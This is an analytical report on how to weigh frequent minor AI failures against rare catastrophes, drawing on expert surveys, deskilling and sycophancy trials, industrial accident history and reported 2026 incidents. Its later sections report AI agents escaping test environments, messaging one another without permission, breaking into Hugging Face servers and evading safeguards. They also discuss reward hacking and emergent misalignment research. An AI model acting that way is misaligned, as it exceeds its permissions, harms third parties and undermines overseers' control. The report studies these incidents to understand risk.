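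An invented example in *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by MIT FutureTech, which helped run the study, shows how little the experts' probabilities matter. In the example, catastrophic harm has a probability of only 5%, severe harm 15% and substantial harm 30%. With the same death tolls, catastrophic harm still accounts for 97% of expected deaths.

The severe level also covers such a wide range that its middle may not represent a typical severe outcome. If severe outcomes typically killed 500,000 people and had a probability of 55%, they would account for 275,000 expected deaths, more than the catastrophic minimum. That would put the severe level first, but it would not support the claim that mild failures cause most of the harm, because the deaths would still come from severe failures.

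A more serious problem is that 21% is the probability of any kind of catastrophe, not specifically of a million deaths. MIT FutureTech reports that when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to rate it by the most severe one. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic. At the US Department of Transportation's $13.2 million per death, $100 billion equals about 7,600 deaths. If every catastrophe were of this kind, the expected cost would be $21 billion, or the equivalent of about 1,600 deaths instead of 210,000.

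### Many small losses can count as a catastrophe

A catastrophic outcome on this scale does not have to be a single event, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described it as one. Experts judged how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over five years, and the definitions do not rule out adding up separate losses. For example, if 20 million people each lost $5,000 to AI-assisted fraud, the total would be $100 billion.

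On the other hand, the scale labels a loss of $100 billion or more "economic collapse", which sounds more like a single crisis than five years of fraud. Experts could reasonably have read the scale either way.

Some clearly added up losses. One wrote that AI financial scams already exceeded the catastrophic threshold, which they put at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years. Another made the same argument about cyberattacks that use AI. A third pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing.

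The team had run into this problem before the survey began. It first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because estimates put some current yearly losses above that. (The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.)

A minority of such answers could strongly affect the average. If 15% of the experts on cyberattacks and weapons had assigned 100% to catastrophic harm because they thought the losses were already that large, and the rest had averaged 7%, the overall average would still be 21%.

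The study is therefore weaker evidence against the importance of frequent harm than its headline suggests. One of the five risks with the highest average severity is false or misleading information that AI systems produce inadvertently. This category includes wrong search answers, which people often cite as examples of minor failure. Experts gave it a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm, but some may have imagined a war that started over a false report, while others may have imagined the combined harm from billions of small errors.

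The study's totals also include risks other than failures, such as job losses from AI that works as intended and harms from poor regulation and competition between developers.

### How far to trust the probabilities

The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting. People who are worried about AI may have been more likely to take part, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. According to the study itself, domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the most accurate general forecasters do. The experts also disagreed most about how likely catastrophic harm was.

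Choosing the highest figures adds another bias. If all 24 estimates contain random errors, the highest ones are more likely than the rest to be too high.

Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a much larger catastrophe, one that kills about 800 million people. Multiplying these gives between 80,000 and 2.8 million expected deaths. So a forecaster can think catastrophe is far less likely than the Delphi experts do and still arrive at a higher expected death toll. This is typical of heavy-tailed risks, but it also makes many people suspicious of such calculations.

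### Objections to multiplying by small probabilities

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) takes the suspicion to its extreme. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal does not believe him, so the mugger raises the offer until even a minuscule chance that he is honest makes the deal look worthwhile. The example suggests that expected value might be able to justify anything.

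One response is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But then the answer depends on how one divides up the risk. A driver could ignore the 1-in-10-million risk of death on each car journey and never wear a seat belt, though the risk over a lifetime of driving is far above the threshold. Similarly, 1,000 AI systems that each had a 1-in-10-million chance of causing a disaster would together have about a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing one.

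A threshold of one in a million would not exclude the Delphi estimates, which are all at least 5%, or even the tournament forecasts. The objection to those figures is that they may be wrong.

A trillion-dollar disaster has an expected cost of $5 billion a year if its yearly chance is 1 in 200, but $50 million if the chance is 1 in 20,000. If nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth, critics can fairly object that the expected cost is a guess presented as a measurement.

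Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose using wide bands instead of precise probabilities where there is little historical evidence. They adapt a method engineers use for nuclear power stations, in which analysts trace the steps that could lead to an accident and estimate each one. They also want analysts to write down the assumptions behind every estimate so that others can challenge them.

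Giving the disaster's probability as a range makes it easier to see when the evidence cannot settle whether it or the mild failures do more expected harm. If the yearly chance of the trillion-dollar disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, its expected cost is $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Mild failures that cost $20 billion a year would clearly do more expected harm, but if they cost $2 billion, nobody could tell which did more.

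Leaving the disaster out because its probability is unknown treats that probability as zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. Someone who gives equal weight to 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000 should expect a cost of about $2.5 billion a year, which is still half of what they would expect if they were certain of 1 in 200. The critic can answer that this lets anyone raise the total by inventing a frightening number, so an estimate should get weight only if there is a plausible account of how the disaster would happen.

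Estimates of the harm from minor failures can also be very uncertain. Plausible guesses about the yearly harm from wrong search summaries differed by a factor of 1,500. Researchers could narrow that range with surveys and experiments, but they can't run an experiment to measure how often AI causes a million deaths.

### Giving the worst cases extra weight

The legal scholar Noam Kolt worries that regulators will neglect such risks. Taleb, who worked on the epidemic data above, popularised the term "black swan" for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt uses "algorithmic black swan" to mean a large-scale harm to society from the widespread adoption of unsafe AI. For example, a system that runs a water network might save energy by cutting off power to the treatment plants.

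Kolt argues that lawmakers, like everyone else, tend to ignore rare disasters, and that conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Kolt also argues that the companies that build AI systems do not pay for most of the damage to society, so they have little incentive to prevent it.

Kolt recommends that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules give more weight to worst-case outcomes. This needs a further argument, because multiplying the harm from a disaster by its probability already gives the full expected harm. Extra weight makes sense if analysts usually underestimate the probability, or if they leave out disasters that nobody has thought of. It makes less sense for the Delphi figures, which may already be too high.

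### Harm that nobody can undo

Another argument for caution does not depend on disasters making up most of the expected harm. Grey and Segerie give the extreme version, that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to smaller permanent harms.

An AI system might bring benefits of $10 billion a year but have a 5% chance of a hidden defect that does $50 billion of harm a year. A year of testing would reveal the defect. If the operator could withdraw a faulty system after a year, releasing the system immediately would bring nearly $10 billion of expected benefit and $2.5 billion of expected harm, so there would be no reason to wait. But if the harm continued for 20 years whatever anyone did, the expected harm would be $50 billion, and a year of testing would be well worth the lost benefits.

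Part of the difference is that permanent harm lasts longer, which a correct total already includes. The rest is the value of keeping options open until more is known, which economists call option value. Adding up the harm from past failures does not measure it.

An average can also hide the danger of a single large loss. A society can absorb a $5 billion loss every year for 200 years but may not survive losing the same $1 trillion total in the first year, because it cannot draw on what it would have produced in later years.

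This argument covers fewer disasters than it may seem to. Many losses of $100 billion are recoverable, so a large part of what counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study may not be permanent. Common failures can also do permanent harm when they kill people, although society can learn from the first deaths and prevent later ones. Harm that builds up slowly may be hard to reverse too. Delaying a system also does permanent harm if it would have saved lives.

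### The strike on a school in Minab

AI may already have contributed to one disaster. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

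Bloomberg reported in September that Maven, an AI system the US military uses to find targets, had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. The headline mentions only AI, but investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts as well as too much reliance on AI.

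The Pentagon began an investigation in March but delayed the intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished in late October. EconoTimes reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, it is unclear how carefully that person checked the recommendation.

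If human analysts working from the same old images would also have targeted the school, the failure was in the data, and the children would probably have died even without Maven. But if analysts with more time would have looked for newer images and seen a school, relying on Maven may have caused 157 deaths.

At $13.2 million per death, the strike caused about $2.1 billion of harm, equivalent to 620 million people each losing ten minutes. That is roughly 80 times the estimated cost of the 716 automated-vehicle crashes of known severity between 2021 and 2024. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the strike would not have happened without an AI failure, the expected harm from that failure is about $207 million, still eight times the cost of those crashes.

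On the Delphi scale, the strike would count as severe, the same level as an attack that killed 900,000 people. Whether this one event belongs in the total could matter more than thousands of well-documented minor failures, but the best evidence about it is in a report that the Pentagon has not released.

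## Harm that builds up through repeated use

Accumulative harm develops through repeated use or interacting effects. Unlike a missile strike, which happens on a particular day and can be investigated, it involves no single event that is clearly harmful. Li and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many conversations the assistant keeps endorsing the same account and learns which explanations the user accepts, until the user finds it hard to consider any others.

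A tester might find nothing wrong with any one of these replies. If every reply passes, the measured failure rate is zero, so the formula gives an aggregate harm of zero even if the user ends up with no friends.

Excessive agreement is arguably a minor failure, in which case this harm would support the thesis. But frequent use of AI can also cause accumulative harm when the AI works as intended. For example, a student who gets a correct answer to every homework question may learn nothing.

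### Why adding up failures can give the wrong total

Suppose the first flattering answer a person gets does $1 of harm, the second $2, and so on up to $10 for the tenth. Ten answers to one person then do $55 of harm, but one answer to each of ten people does only $10. A researcher who tested flattering answers one at a time would put the harm at $10 in both cases. This method could also overestimate the harm, because people might learn to ignore flattery.

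The formula can still give the right total if its severity weight is an average over people's real histories of use, but nobody can find that average by grading single answers.

The same error can also harm many people, and harm each of them repeatedly. Suppose 20 employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If they make their mistakes independently, a good applicant loses two chances out of 20 on average, and almost nobody loses all 20. If they all use the same software and it always rejects the same people, one good applicant in ten is rejected by every employer. The number of wrong rejections is the same, but the harm is probably much greater.

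Shared errors do extra damage when people depend on having independent sources, as when a patient gets a second opinion from a doctor who uses the same AI model as the first doctor. Some shared errors don't have this effect. If a million people read the same wrong date, their losses add up to the same total whether one flaw or a million separate flaws misled them.

Different kinds of harm can also make one another worse. Li and colleagues describe how flattery could encourage a user to share more private details, which reveal the user's insecurities. A system with a hidden aim could exploit those insecurities to steer the user's choices. They acknowledge that no study they cite has shown this whole sequence.

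### Why people may underestimate such harm

Li and colleagues give three reasons why safety work may neglect accumulative harm:

- It is hard to see. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence or independence leaves no such record.
- It is hard to attribute. If a person becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were lonely, or both.
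- It is hard to measure. Researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time. An average can hide a group that suffers, but searching through many small groups can produce false findings.

Companies may also find it easier to give a team a clearly recorded failure to fix than a trend that takes months to observe.

These reasons explain how accumulative harm could be large without anyone noticing, but they do not show that it is large. If it did not exist, there would be no record of it either. Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it occurs in every system. They want researchers to study it instead of treating the lack of evidence as a sign of safety. Accumulative harm could be the largest harm missing from the total, or it could be negligible.

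Their comparison with social media also gives reasons for caution. In one study they cite, greater use went with better momentary wellbeing for some adolescents, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Another found that exposure to opposing views can increase political polarisation, so making chatbots more argumentative might not help. To detect harmful patterns, companies would also have to examine long histories of private conversations, which creates a privacy risk.

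### When smaller harms lead to a catastrophe

This report has so far counted mild and catastrophic harm separately, but Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that mild harm can lead to catastrophic harm. An existential catastrophe would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. On the "decisive" hypothesis, it comes from a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse of society. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

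The process starts with a local disturbance, such as a software bug. The disturbance spreads through connected systems and grows as some of them use incorrect output from others. Past some threshold, a small further change can transform the whole network.

When failures cause a collapse only after enough of them accumulate, it is hard to say how severe any one failure was. Suppose a society can withstand 99 disruptions that cost $1 million each, but the 100th brings on a collapse that costs $1 trillion. If the last disruption gets all the blame for the collapse, the other 99 were mild. If all 100 share the blame equally, each did about $10 billion of harm and none was mild. Both accounts fit the same events, so there may be no single right answer to how much of the harm came from mild failures.

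However, the disruptions Kasirzadeh has in mind are serious. The paper's main thought experiment, set in 2040, includes attacks on power grids, engineered pathogens and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. It gives little reason to think that wrong dates in search results could add up to a collapse. Kasirzadeh also does not say where the thresholds lie.

Bales (2025) makes a similar argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He argues that AI causes several kinds of harm, and that these interact to make the total much worse than the sum of the parts, resulting in an existential catastrophe. They interact mainly because some harms leave society less able to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, and disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problems are. Frequent attacks could use up money and staff, much as COVID-19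 left the British health system with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people, who hold much of the power to act, might not notice that public hospitals were failing, because they could pay for private ones.

When harms interact, their shares of the total don't add up to 100%. Suppose two harms would cost $10 billion each on their own but $35 billion together. Preventing either one would save $25 billion, or 71% of the total, so by this measure each accounts for most of the harm.

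Bales argues that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is more likely than not, and deliberately concentrates on cases where things go badly. Bales acknowledges that harms can offset each other, for instance if dramatic accidents led to careful regulation that prevented other harms. Some of the harms on Bales's list, such as lower wages from automation, can occur without any AI failure.

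### Measuring outcomes instead of failures

Researchers can look for accumulative harm by measuring what happens to people, without first deciding which outputs were failures. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign people to use an AI system or not, or to use different versions of it. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the system probably caused the difference, even if nobody noticed anything wrong or filed an incident report. A trial can also detect benefits, because outcomes such as skill and loneliness can improve or worsen, whereas incident databases don't record the people AI helped.

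Trials can miss harms too. A trial with a few hundred people is unlikely to include a rare disaster, and it cannot easily test the theories of Kasirzadeh and Bales, because the treatment and control groups live in the same economy and political system. It may also miss small effects. A trial needs roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ), and about 40,000 in each group for an effect a tenth as large. An effect that small might still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

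### Doctors who got used to AI help

Some of the most direct evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting these growths. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The study compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

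| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, but their detection rate without AI still fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found growths in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Those patients had no way of knowing that their growths had been missed, and nobody would have filed an AI incident report because the AI was off.

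Judging by these figures, trials of such software may also exaggerate its benefits. After the software arrived, the doctors' detection rate was 22.4% without it and 25.3% with it, but a few months earlier their rate without it had been at least as high as 25.3%. If using the software makes doctors worse at working without it, comparing only the examinations after it arrived overstates how much it helps.

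Examinations were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the software arrived, so something else may have caused the fall. The number of procedures nearly doubled, to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could explain the result. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months, though their habits might have changed. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, so the harm to patients may be small.

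A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was no better than at the start once the team adjusted for differences between patients.

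Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also excluded the smallest growths, which doctors may be most likely to miss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a drop to about 23%, so it does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

### Chatbots, flattery and loneliness

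*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated flattery on 1,364 American adults. Over three weeks, participants had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while another group had no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

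It is less clear that the tenth flattering conversation did more damage than the first. People felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, even though it remembered nothing from earlier sessions. But most of their other reactions stayed flat or declined slightly, and they were already more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice early on. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them.

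The trial may overstate the effect of everyday flattery, because the researchers chose topics in which the user had done something unwise or was considering it. But the effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, so they could be widespread. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

How much these harms matter again depends on the tiny severity weight given to each one. If 100 million people each lost a thousandth of a healthy year, they would lose 100,000 healthy years in total, equal to 2,500 deaths that each take away 40 years of life. If each person lost a hundred-thousandth of a healthy year instead, the total would equal only 25 deaths. Nobody knows which of these losses per person is closer to the harm from a 0.19-point drop in social satisfaction.

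Trials of chatbots have mostly found no clear effect on loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation, by text or voice and on personal or other topics, for four weeks. In the revised analysis, they detected no significant effect of these differences on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people used it more. All the groups had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

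*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared two groups over three weeks. One used a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes on most days, and the other played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health, though its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. Li and colleagues also cite research in which people felt less lonely for a short time after using an AI companion.

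The average change across users can be near zero even when a few people are seriously harmed. OpenAI says effects on a small group may not show up in its own usage data. If 2% of users each scored five points higher on a loneliness scale and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.1 points.

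## Whether minor failures warn of serious ones

If minor and severe failures have the same causes, removing those causes prevents both, and there is less need to choose between them.

The idea that minor failures warn of serious ones comes from factory safety. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, a pioneer of accident prevention, estimated that of every 330 accidents at work, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

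Some people take the triangle to mean that the ratio is stable, so that halving the minor accidents would also halve the major ones. Others take it to mean only that minor and major accidents share causes. The claim about causes can be true even if the ratio is not stable. Suppose a factory has two hazards, with these results over ten years:

| Hazard | Events with minor injuries or none | Deaths |
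|---|---|---|
| Slippery floors | 1,000 | 1 |
| Corroded pipes | 10 | 5 |

Each hazard causes both minor and fatal events, but repairing the floors would prevent 99% of the minor events and only a sixth of the deaths. A manager who judged safety by the number of minor events would repair the floors first, even though replacing the pipes would prevent the other five sixths of the deaths.

### The evidence for a stable ratio

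Heinrich's data no longer seem to exist. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, describes unsuccessful attempts to find them and shows that Heinrich's account changed between editions of his book. In 1931 Heinrich wrote that all 330 accidents had the same cause. He later described them as accidents "of the same kind", and later still he added that they involved the same person. He never explained these changes.

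Heinrich's "major injury" was a broader category than many safety managers think, covering any injury that someone reported to an insurer or a state compensation official. Most of these were not deaths or even fractures, so we can infer almost nothing about deaths from the ratio. The ratio also can't apply to every kind of accident. As Manuele points out, it would mean that a builder who falls from the tenth floor has a 10-in-11 chance of escaping unhurt.

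Between 1999 and 2003, American insurance claims for injuries fell about three times as much for claims worth less than $2,000 as for those worth $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as much as for those above $50,000. Claim value is an imperfect measure of severity, because rising medical costs can push the same injury into a higher band. Still, a gap this large is hard to reconcile with a stable ratio of minor to serious injuries.

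Manuele also denies that minor and serious accidents generally share causes, because in his experience many serious injuries came from unusual events with complicated causes. But he thinks frequent accidents that involve a lot of energy, such as those with electricity or heavy vehicles, may predict severe ones.

### What happened at 25,000 mines

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) uses records from more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether minor incidents at a mine in one year predict deaths there in the next.

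The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death the following year. The right-hand column adjusts for the other types of incident and the number of hours worked.

| Incident | On its own | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | No clear effect |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 | No clear effect |
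| Reportable incident without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the apparent effect of disabling injuries disappears after the adjustment, partly because larger mines have more of every kind of incident. Counts of minor AI failures have the same problem, since a popular product will have more minor and more severe failures even if the two are unrelated.

More surprisingly, near misses, in which nobody was hurt, still predicted deaths after the adjustment, while ordinary injuries did not. About three quarters of the near misses were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or face of the mine. Whether falling rock kills someone depends largely on whether anyone is underneath, whereas an ordinary injury such as a sprained ankle could hardly have been fatal. After adjustment, about 16 near misses raised the odds of a death as much as one disabling injury did.

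Yorio and Moore conclude that mines can reduce the risk of a death by reducing lesser incidents. Their data fit that conclusion but don't prove it. The model does not adjust for whether a mine is underground, and underground mines could have both more rockfalls and more deaths for other reasons.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting part of the refinery had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and some of it escaped and caught fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) concluded that BP's executives had relied too much on injury statistics.

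In July 2004 the BP refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive. Injury rates mainly reflect common accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions. Meanwhile, the equipment was getting worse. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the number of times material escaped from pipes and tanks rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The Department of Energy (2007), summarising a separate inquiry, wrote that BP's reliance on injury rates had created "a false sense of confidence".

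Other minor events did point to the explosion. Flammable vapour had escaped from the same disposal system eight times before. BP investigated only two of these releases as safety incidents, or three according to the Board's press summary. In the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had also risen above the range of its gauge in more than three quarters of start-ups, and BP investigated none of them.

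Minor failures could have warned managers at Texas City of the explosion if they had looked at leaks and overfilled towers instead of counting injuries, which were a very poor guide. Even that warning was less obvious at the time than it looks now. If a tower overfills during most start-ups and nothing explodes, operators may come to see overfilling as normal.

Some incidents at the site also went unreported because staff feared the consequences, according to a 2005 safety plan. When people are afraid to report, a fall in reported minor incidents can mean that an organisation is becoming less safe.

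### How aviation uses near misses

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood what air traffic control had cleared them to do and narrowly escaped crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

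Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of safety incidents from American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often failures occur, and it is hard to say how much the system has contributed to the fall in airline crashes. But the system can be useful without a stable ratio of minor failures to serious ones, because a single report can reveal a confusing instruction that would mislead other crews.

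### Which AI failures are near misses

Some AI failures are minor only by luck. A robotaxi may pass a stopped school bus when no child is crossing, and a coding agent may delete a spare copy of a file instead of the only one. Fixing failures like these should also prevent severe harm. But correcting a wrong date in a search summary will probably do little to prevent a disaster.

Manuele makes an exception for high-energy accidents, and the AI equivalent of high energy might be a system's power to act. An agent with access to a bank account can turn a small misunderstanding into a large loss, whereas a mistake by a chatbot that only writes text usually leads to such a loss only if a person acts on it.

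Two failures can also seem to share a cause when no single fix would prevent both. A search engine may give a shop's old opening hours because its information is outdated, and outdated satellite images reportedly contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. Updating the search index would not update the satellite images.

### Does learning to cheat lead to worse behaviour?

Minor and serious failures in language models could share a more general cause, because one model does many different jobs. Developers train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and some models learn to get the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking might be limited to certain tasks. But if it comes from a wider disregard for what people want, cheating on a programming exercise would warn of much more dangerous behaviour.

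Earlier research had found that training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a test of whether learning to cheat has a similar effect. The researchers took two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, and compared versions that had learned to cheat on coding tasks with versions that had not.

The cheating models showed some other misbehaviour, but both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. The researchers also found more activity in an internal feature of GPT-4o they associate with toxic characters. That could be an early sign of a wider problem, or it could have no effect on the model's behaviour.

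This is weak support for treating cheating as a general warning. It is also weak evidence against doing so, because a 0% score does not rule out rare misbehaviour and both models were much less capable than the agents companies use in 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for answers to the test. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

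Several smaller episodes came first:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
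| By 8 July | Testing has resumed, and the agents regain internet access |
| From 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |

These episodes involved the same behaviour as the breach, so they were more like the overfilled towers at Texas City than the slips and falls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The managers who dealt with the outage in July did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

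After OpenAI found the problem on 5 July, its security team closed a route the agents had used and rebuilt the affected service, which also deleted the agents' messages. Within days the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. Fixing a minor failure prevents a severe one only if the fix removes a cause the two failures share, and this fix left in place what had led the agents to break the rules.

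OpenAI traces those reasons partly to training. Complicated forms of cheating became more common during one training run, and some earned rewards, which may have taught the model to use similar methods later. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent that cannot solve a task and has not learned to stop may try increasingly risky methods.

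One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Others refused to take part. The incident shows that a small failure by one agent can become a larger failure by a group, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

The failures in these tests may be a poor guide to how often deployed products fail, because OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In a later test, using the public ChatGPT's instructions and software cut the models' tendency to break into computer systems by a factor of more than 100.

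OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. The breach was severe compared with an agent leaving a note in May, but minor compared with the disasters OpenAI wants to prevent.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills (2026), citing sources, reported in *Scoop* that these included models evading safeguards and escaping from closed test environments. As far as anyone knows, most of the episodes caused no real-world harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach was the most severe.

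Tens of thousands of minor episodes would make a poor base for a new triangle with the breach at the top, because their number depends heavily on how much testing companies do, and some of the tests deliberately provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escaping was the only way to complete the task. Running the experiment twice as often would produce about twice as many attempts without making the model more dangerous.

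Many episodes can also come from one problem. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during security tests. Its researchers traced them all to "a few connected behaviors", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. The AI Incident Database lists all 19 as one incident, *Incident 1633*, and notes that nobody identified any real-world harm. If OpenAI's episodes also come from a few behaviours, the number of separate causes would matter much more than the number of episodes, because training the models out of those behaviours might prevent thousands of minor failures and some severe ones.

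Some of the minor episodes happened before the breach but were discovered only afterwards. In September, outside researchers found that agents apparently built by OpenAI had left traces on at least 12 more websites. Between May and July, agents had made nearly 30 edits to a teacher's chemistry website, leaving links to help one another with tasks. According to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), researchers think these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

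If so, more than one group of agents tended to cooperate without permission, which supports the idea of a common cause. But this other group seems to have done nothing as serious as the breach, so the tendency alone does not always lead to severe harm.

Noticing a warning sooner helps only if someone acts on it. On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training, according to press reports summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

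### Severe harm with no minor version

Deliberate misuse is the clearest case in which ordinary errors give no warning. A chatbot's error rate on opening hours or dates reveals almost nothing about whether it will refuse to help someone make a biological weapon. Making the chatbot more accurate could even increase the danger, because the attacker would get better help.

Misuse can also have near misses, such as a model giving part of a dangerous answer to a tester who then reports it. But these come from testing the safeguards against misuse. A developer who worked only from users' complaints would never see them, because a real attacker has no reason to complain when the chatbot helps.

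Attempts to cause serious harm may also be too rare for a pattern of failures to appear. A million people may ask a chatbot about opening hours in a day, so the same error will show up many times. If only a few people try to make a weapon with a chatbot's help, the first failure anyone hears about could be one that has already led to an attack.

### How to tell whether a failure is a warning

Investigators usually start with a disaster and look for signs that came before it. They found such signs at both Texas City and OpenAI, but this method cannot show how often the same signs appear when no disaster follows.

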